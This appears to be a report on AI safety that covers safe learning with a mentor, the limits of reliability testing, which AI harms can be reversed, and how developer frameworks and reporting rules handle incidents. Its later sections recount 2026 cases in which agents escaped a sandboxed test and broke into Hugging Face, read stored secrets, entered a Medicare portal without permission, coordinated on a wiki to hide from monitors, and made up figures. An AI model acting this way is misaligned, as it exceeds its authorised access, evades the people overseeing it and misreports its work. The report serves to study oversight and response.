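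At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on it, provided that none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs together gives the chance of getting through all $T$ steps:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ is the action, and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the learner asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps.

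Multiplying the chances of surviving each mistake gives a very different result from averaging the risk over all steps. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per step is one in 100,000, which looks excellent by the usual standard. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 mistakes is about one in 23,000.

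The learner never sees the payoffs. It would find out if a catastrophe happened, but otherwise not how close it came to one. To learn from the mentor's answers, it therefore needs a way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss in safety at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They call this local generalization.

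Even so, the paper's first theorem shows that for any learner whose rate of questions to the mentor falls to zero, there are problems in which the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

An example with round numbers shows how. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk. The other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 at its middle. Which action is safe varies at random from section to section, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to predict the next. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions can cover at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and it picks the risky action about 450,000 times. The average risk each time is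 only one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000. The proof increases the number of sections as $T$ grows, so that the learner never asks enough questions to cover them all.

The learner in this example is helpless because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. The second main theorem assumes a pattern by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the learner knows that a doctor treats every growth above a certain size and no others. Once it has seen her treat a growth of 6 millimetres and leave one of 5 millimetres, it is unsure only about sizes in between. The theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations its policies can sort in every possible way, and the situations must not be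 concentrated too heavily on awkward cases. If an adversary chooses the situations freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stronger condition.

Under these conditions, an algorithm with two parts brings both the extra risk of catastrophe and how often it queries the mentor down towards zero. The first part limits the number of mistakes the learner makes. It keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following, queries the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the answers. The second part limits how dangerous each mistake can be by querying the mentor whenever the proposed action would take the learner too far from any situation in which the mentor, when queried, chose that action.

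### When actions change what comes next

In that model the learner and the mentor face the same situations, so it can't fully represent the two doors, where the wrong choice changes everything that follows. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes with no resets and no guaranteed way back. Regret now compares the total reward the learner and the mentor each collect when they start in the same state and follow their own choices. A learner behind the wrong door has a regret of $T-1$, so ending up in the trap no longer counts as success.

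Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the learner's average loss per step compared with the mentor still shrinks to zero, as does the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor a question. In the two-door example, the learner needs to ask only once. They believe this is the first such guarantee for problems with irreversible moves and an unlimited number of states.

The proof reuses the earlier kind of result. Because the algorithm does not use payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, however that function defines catastrophe. The proof can therefore apply the guarantee to a payoff function that penalises the learner for drifting into states the mentor would be less likely to reach. If the total drift is small, the learner mostly ends up where the mentor would have, and earns about as much as the mentor would.

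The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. The bound on questions depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table gives the share of steps spent asking, leaving out constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
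| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

These are worst-case bounds, and a learner might need far fewer questions on a real problem. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting it with existing data could help a great deal.

### What the mentor has to know

The theorems guarantee only that the learner will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the period, the learner may have about a 10% chance too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those uses if no such mentor is available.

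A mentor who acts safely may still fail to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never take some very dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if someone else proposes it. A learner that copies such a person may therefore be safe where one that asks the person to approve its own ideas is not. OpenAI lists human approval of an agent's actions among its safeguards, but approval works only if the reviewer can tell which actions are harmful.

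The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts, so asking for help is prevention rather than monitoring. The theorems account for how many questions the learner asks, but not for how long it waits for the answers.

Safety then depends on the learner noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, because a learner that mistakes a new kind of danger for a familiar case won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues call detecting the unfamiliar a major open problem, but the theorems assume that the learner measures the distance between situations perfectly. The theorems also assume that the learner sees everything relevant about its situation, which an agent working through e-mail rarely does.

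They would like to find ways for a learner to be cautious without a mentor, perhaps by learning from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe. Someone who has had serious food poisoning, for example, tends to be more careful afterwards. The model doesn't cover such lessons, which would help only with dangers that have milder versions.

### How long a clean record has to be

There is a strict statistical limit to what an operator can prove by skipping these difficulties and running the system for a long time to show that it doesn't fail.

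Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or about 3. So if the system runs for $n$ hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If one unit runs for a year without failing, that shows only that it probably fails less than once every four months on average. If it failed more often than that, a year without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours by the same standard would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

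Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one such requirement, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft systems. The limit formally excluded software faults. They say that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, this rate means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, which doesn't seem unreasonable to ask. But a 10% chance at that rate implies about 100 million flying hours, a thirtieth of what it would take to prove the rate, so the fleet could retire without an accident and still not have shown that it met the requirement.

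In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single unit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 units running side by side would still take 114 years to produce one failure. Testing many copies in real use would also expose people to the catastrophic failure that the test is meant to rule out.

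Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't remove the limit. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose testers had removed bugs one at a time, and extended the trend to the reliability they wanted. They projected that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program, to reveal the last bug that had to be removed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

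A fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how bad it might be. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repaired safety-critical program except to run it for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure. This is awkward for an operator who promises to notice and fix problems, because each fix changes the system whose record was supposed to be evidence of its safety.

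Redundancy has the same problem. Three versions of a program that vote on each output could be extremely reliable if they failed independently, but an experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

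Some systems can be tested in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for their requirement falls to about 16 months if a system gets only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. The tests have to resemble real use, though, and testers need a quick way to tell whether each answer is right. Other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system, can also support a stronger claim than the record alone. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with the record helps, but not enough to establish that complex software meets the most demanding requirements.

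The safety case sketched earlier for a public AI model puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below one in ten million. Supporting that claim from the track record alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

The same arithmetic applies to mentors. If a surgeon has performed 3,000 operations without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the surgeon's rate of catastrophe is below about one in 1,000. No mentor has a record with a danger that nobody has ever faced, so trust in a mentor's judgement about it has to rest on an understanding of the danger itself. Physicists relied on this kind of understanding when they calculated whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere.

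## Which harms from AI systems can be undone, and what do current rules say about the rest?

For many harms from AI, people can judge in advance roughly how fast the damage would spread, whether anyone would see it, and what they could undo afterwards. For example, a company can restart a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a file that strangers have already copied. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, one of a set of questions from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), suggests asking of each risk what its warning signs are, who should look for them, how soon it might happen, and how people could recover and at what cost.

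The table gives answers to similar questions for six kinds of harm. The answers are rough judgements, and each row covers both mild and severe cases.

| Harm | Speed | Visibility | What people can restore | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour of a hosted model | Seconds per answer | Good where the developer keeps logs, poor for subtle errors | The service, but not what users did with the answers | The developer |
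| Data destroyed by an agent | Seconds | Obvious for deletions, poor for small changes | Whatever is in an intact backup | The company using the agent |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to months | Often poor until the damage appears | Most systems and data, but not secrecy or lives | The victims and their software suppliers |
| Help with biological weapons | Minutes for the help, months for the weapon | Fair in the developer's logs, poor afterwards | Very little after a release | The developer, then police and health authorities |
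| Stolen or openly released weights | Hours to copy, years of use | A release is public, but a theft may be secret | Nothing, since copies remain | Whoever faces each misuse |
| Loss of human control | Unknown, perhaps hours or decades | Poor if the system hides or the change is slow | Possibly nothing | People who may no longer be able to |

### When someone can still switch the model off

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it everywhere at once. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its research jobs with a system called Control Room. Each job has an ID, and whenever it requests output from a model, the server checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a decision to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse every request.

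Reaching the decision can take much longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. The target for issuing an alert is also 30 minutes, so about an hour could pass between the first suspicion and the pause. The automatic pause that OpenAI proposed a month later would remove much of that delay.

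Stopping a model does not reverse what it has already done. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had uploaded a workbook to public hosting services. Ending the job would not have deleted those copies. When an agent destroys a customer's data, the developer can only prevent a repeat, and the customer has to restore the data.

Cyberattacks can cause both repairable and irreparable harm. Victims can rebuild servers and issue new passwords, but they can't make copied files secret again, and patients may die if an attack cuts the power to a hospital. The harm can also last longer if victims are slow to fix the security flaws that attackers use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding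 each step. Suppose an attacker uses such a model to find 200 flaws, and software makers can fix 50 a week. Even if the makers learn of all 200 on the first day, they will need four weeks to fix them, and their customers will then have to install the fixes.

An attack can also target the monitoring, which could leave the developer less able to respond to harm. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes (sealed environments for running models) or monitors could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks.

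With biological weapons, the developer's last chance to withhold help comes long before the harm. A model might give the crucial help in an afternoon, but the attacker then has to obtain materials, grow the agent, prepare it and release it. Once the answer has passed the developer's filter, stopping the attack falls to others, such as firms that screen DNA orders, who may not know there is anything to look for. A developer that finds the conversation in its logs a week later can still warn them, so reviewing logs has some value even though it can't take back the answer. After a contagious agent is released, health authorities can only limit the number of deaths. OpenAI expects that the worst such agents could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards".

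### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, logs or off switch, and can retrain it to remove its refusals.

That is true whether someone stole the weights or the developer published them. A thief has reason to hide the theft, so the developer may not start responding for months. But a thief may keep the weights private, whereas an open release gives them to everyone, including people who will use them for research or defence.

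In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, recommended against restricting open releases of model weights at that time. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised the government instead to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting future releases.

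The NTIA reasoned mainly that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, though it didn't rule them out for later models. It considered marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that already posed by hosted models, search engines and other existing tools. It also gave weight to the benefits. Researchers can examine and modify an open model, small companies can build on it without paying one of a few large developers, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone else.

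The government could monitor the use of an open model after its release, but it couldn't take the model back. If officials found that criminals were using the model to design weapons, they could restrict the next model, but the criminals would keep the one they had. Officials would also miss many uses, because people can run the model on their own machines.

The NTIA's argument requires that problems with one generation of models give enough warning to hold back a later, more dangerous one, but it doesn't require anyone to recall a model. If developers release a new generation every six months, and the government takes 18 months to get from the first signs of harm to a working restriction, three more generations will be public by then. In that case, the policy is safe only if the first signs appear at least four generations before a model that could do unacceptable harm.

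Tests of hosted models could give earlier warning. If open models usually match the best hosted ones after a year, these tests give about a year's notice of what open models will be able to do. In the example, the government needs 18 months to introduce a restriction, so a year's notice would still be too short unless it prepared the restriction beforehand.

An argument like the one Arrow and Fisher made about the redwood forest also supports waiting before each release. A developer can publish weights later but can't recall them once they are published. It could host the model for six months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights. Hosting alone wouldn't reveal what people could do after retraining the model, so testers have to do that retraining themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests should imitate an attacker who fine-tunes the model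 if the company plans to release the weights. Waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers and small companies lose months of use, and a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime.

Judging each release only by its marginal risk also lets small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. A rule for open weights therefore needs to limit the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

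One developer's irreversible release could also help other developers justify weaker safeguards on hosted models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to a model with "critical risk". Among other conditions, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

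The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't recommend for or against restricting open weights. It recognises their value for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also notes that open weights can't be recalled after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse outside monitored systems is harder to prevent and trace. Evidence of danger is therefore of little use unless it arrives before release, though this doesn't show that the NTIA was wrong about the models of 2024.

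### Slow changes that nobody can reverse

Loss of human control is the hardest row of the table to fill in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers for this risk, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. A model in the top tier is so stealthy that monitoring its behaviour and written reasoning can't reliably show whether it is evading control. A safety argument based on monitoring and response therefore fails at its first premise for such a model.

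Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control slowly and visibly, without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes these institutions to rely less on people, which gives them less reason to serve people. The paper compares this to states funded by oil, which can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

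Changes in one part of society would also make changes elsewhere harder to resist. A company that makes its money without workers can spend some of it lobbying for weaker labour laws, and a government that collects most of its revenue from such companies has reason to listen.

A slow change can become irreversible without any dramatic event. Suppose, for example, that people's political influence falls by a tenth each year, and they need at least half of their original influence to reverse the trend. After six years they have 53% left, and after seven they have 48%, which is too little to reverse it. The seventh year's loss is smaller than any of the previous six, so someone looking only at the yearly losses might conclude that the problem was easing.

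Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and nobody has measured a decline in human influence like the one they describe. Their argument depends on the claim that people would fail to act together while they still could. Critics might reply that governments have reversed slow damage before, for example by banning the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and that AI advisers could help people see what they were losing. But the ozone problem was easier because scientists could measure the ozone and companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. There is no agreed measure of human influence, and the companies and officials best placed to stop its decline might be gaining from it.

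Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to cope. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse. Peck's second grain elevator failed in a similar way, when minor changes in load broke piles that were already near their limit.

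On this view, a regulator who assesses each harm separately may judge all of them tolerable and still miss the danger they pose together, because every repair relies on the same courts, newspapers and public trust. The regulator would need to monitor how well those institutions work as well as count incidents. It is hard to show that the harms combine in this way, since societies also adapt to repeated shocks and sometimes become better at handling them.

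### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning it prepares tests and safeguards for it in advance, only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people couldn't already cause the harm with earlier tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines the last criterion as an outcome whose severe harms, once it happens, "are immediately felt", or are inevitable because no feasible measures could remedy them.

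The "or" means that a slow harm can qualify if nobody can remedy it. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could lead to a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities, which the company considers "potentially irremediable".

This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for first, because slow harms that people can repair leave more room to wait and respond. But in effect it relies on monitoring and response for every harm that fails the criterion, and the criterion doesn't cover whether anyone would notice the harm. Slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, for example, could go uncorrected for years, like the one wrong digit a day in the customer records.

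Gradual disempowerment would probably meet the fifth criterion but still not qualify, because it is hard to measure and may not count as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and people could lose most of their say over how they are governed without any of these.

When OpenAI adopted the criteria in April 2025, it also moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, without naming which, and referred in the same sentence to the definition of severe harm. Persuasion might have failed the fifth criterion, since people can usually argue back against propaganda, but it might instead have failed on severity, on measurability or on several criteria at once.

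OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Investigations happen after release and may finish too late to protect an election. If investigators need three weeks to expose an influence campaign that began ten days before a vote, they can still close the accounts, but officials are unlikely to hold the vote again.

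OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, it had promised to revise the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by mid-November.

### How other developers treat the problem

OpenAI's criteria drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which contains almost the same fifth criterion. In the framework, Meta commits not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe unless it can first reduce the risk. This commitment matters more for developers that publish weights, because they can't reverse the release.

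Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its own framework. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that should show when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. This works only if capabilities don't jump between tests. The framework also sets separate security levels for model weights, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards.

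Anthropic came closest to a rule about timely response in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since rewritten. For models above a certain level of danger, those versions required the company to show that it would find and fix failures such as jailbreaks promptly enough to keep attackers from gaining meaningful help towards a catastrophe. The required speed therefore depended on the attacker's progress, whereas OpenAI's "Usage Monitoring" claim requires only an "acceptable time frame".

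### What the European Code requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet the safety and security duties. Developers who sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

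Developers must also look for other risks that could affect society as a whole. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the factors they must consider include whether harm could happen too fast for attempts to limit it, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code therefore treats speed and irreversibility as separate factors and requires neither, so developers can also consider a harm that is slow but permanent.

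These factors help a developer decide which risks belong on its list, but they don't by themselves require it to prevent an irreversible harm instead of monitoring for it. For example, OpenAI covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but has set no capability tiers for it, and believes that measures such as monitoring after release may address it better than tests beforehand.

### Reporting deadlines and the speed of harm

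Several rules also require developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
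| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code's reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved or, in the case of infrastructure, has reasonable grounds to suspect it. In California the deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, and in New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. None of these deadlines limits how long a developer can take to detect an incident, so one that takes six months to notice a theft can still report it on time.

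The AI Act sets similar deadlines for a different group of systems, those it classes as high-risk because of how people use them. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the general limit is 15 days, but it falls to 10 if the system may have caused a death and to 2 in the most urgent cases.

Most of the fast harms in the first table would be over before a report was due. An agent can delete a database in seconds. A thief can copy a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and the European deadline for reporting the theft is five days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Even if the developer knew about such an attack from the first minute, it would be four-fifths over by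 the Code's shortest reporting deadline.

Reporting is still worthwhile because it mainly helps people prepare for the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code lets a developer submit an incomplete first report before finishing its investigation, as long as it records what is missing. The developer must also report any patterns in its monitoring data, such as near misses, that it can reasonably connect to the incident. These could be useful warning signs for other developers.

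Reporting could also help stop a first incident if weeks pass between the warning and the harm. If a developer discovers that a user has obtained help with a pathogen, a report within 24 hours could reach the police while the user is still buying equipment. Even 15 days might be soon enough. But the developer would have to report before anyone was hurt, and the California law often doesn't require that. It counts the theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The developer has to report that even if nobody has been harmed. The European rule on stolen weights also applies before anyone uses them to do harm.

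OpenAI has added a voluntary policy for disclosing incidents to the public. Fried and Sabin report that it allows six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer. The public may therefore learn last about the incidents that do the most harm to other people, although OpenAI can issue a short notice before it finishes investigating.

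A slow loss of human influence, or gradual disempowerment, would probably not trigger any of these duties. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident, so no developer could name the day it became aware of one.

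## How quickly have AI developers detected and stopped failures?

Reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, and in several recent cases the developer took weeks to find out. The table covers six failures, one of which has two rows because two companies detected it separately. A dash means the accounts discussed below give no date.

| Failure | Start | First sign | Detection | Effective response | Disclosure |
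|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o (2025) | 25 April | Before release | 27 April | 28–29 April | 29 April |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations (2026) | April | – | – | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki (2026) | 24 May | 2 June | – | 22 June, with a brief return on 1–2 July | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal (2026) | 18 June | – | 11 August | – | 10 September, to the government |
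| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (2026): OpenAI's side | 8 July | Late May | 19 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| The same attack: Hugging Face's side | 9 July, reaching production systems on 11 July | – | About 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot (2026) | 20 September | 15 minutes later | 18 minutes later | About 2.5 hours later | Late September |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

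The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a difficult hacking test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got out and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows the company had several chances to stop them beforehand.

In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it overnight and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

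The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. That was early enough for almost any response, but staff chose not to respond. They responded on 5 July, but agents were back online less than two days after the rebuild. The safety argument therefore failed first at its third premise, that a response exists and works, and only later because of slow detection.

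Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another in May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't realise that this was happening or why it mattered. The post says the early signs "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

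### Two companies, one attack

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, the agents obtained internal settings and credentials from one of Hugging Face's production servers. By 05:04 they had shared working credentials with other agents. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

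Hugging Face stopped them without OpenAI's help. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. That was about 58 hours after they first took credentials from a production server. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that week began on Monday, detection took more than 40 of the 58 hours and the response took less than 15. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

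Hugging Face could reverse part of the harm. Staff replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and found no tampering with public models, but they couldn't recall the copied code and data. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the kind of test they were taking.

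OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, almost six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned only suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. After comparing their findings, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

To apply the timing condition, suppose the harm limit was that agents must not break into another company's production systems, in this case Hugging Face's. The agents had been on the internet for 76.5 hours when they broke in. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the tests. At that speed, they would have needed an alert by about 11 p.m. on 10 July to begin stopping the tests before the break-in. The actual alert came about eight and a half days too late.

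Agents did further damage during those five and a half hours. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Shutting everything down took longer. Staff had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, but they found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

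### Failures that took longer to find

OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal without authorisation. The agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines and opened both public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found the case on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI informed the Australian government 30 days later. By 11 August it was too late to limit the intrusion, which took place in June, but an earlier notice would have let the government check its own systems sooner.

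The wiki case was much easier to notice. The site, a disused reference for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000, and Fortune (2026) reports that they used the pages to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. A volunteer or staff moderator noticed within nine days but could only delete pages, and the agents kept making new ones. Willison, a software developer whose blog sets out the dates, counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, two weeks after the moderator first stepped in.

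The agents' activity fell to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down. If so, someone at the company knew about the problem more than two months before outside researchers described it publicly. The day after their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

Other disclosures were slow too. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI published in mid-September, some of which it had discovered on 25 May. In one of those, a model used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and made some up. The breaches by Anthropic's models went back to April, so at least three months passed before the company disclosed them on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes these breaches, too,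 as accidents during testing.

Late discovery matters most when copies are spreading. OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which agents had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăspat de sub control*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI says it is working to get third parties to remove the images, but people may already have seen them.

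### A failure that the developer could reverse

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, published a few days later, the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted around four days.

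This is close to the best case for noticing and fixing a failure. Millions of people were using the model, the flattery was plain to many of them, and OpenAI had kept the old version. Yet some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because its other tests looked good. There were also earlier signs of a wider problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling e-mails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Restoring the old model ended the update's effect on new conversations but did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

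### What OpenAI's new targets allow

OpenAI said in August that it measures its two half-hour targets, one for the alert and one for the pause, from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, not from when the activity begins. The company could therefore meet both targets for a failure that its monitors had missed for eight weeks. To judge whether an alert is timely, a reviewer would also need to know how long the activity went on before the system surfaced it.

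If the monitors had detected the theft of credentials at Hugging Face when it happened, at 04:38, and staff had then used the full hour, the pause would have come at about 05:38. That is more than ten hours before the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, so the pause could have prevented nearly all of the later damage. But the agents had already shared the credentials at 05:04. A one-hour response would therefore be fast enough only if the harm limit allows some stolen credentials.

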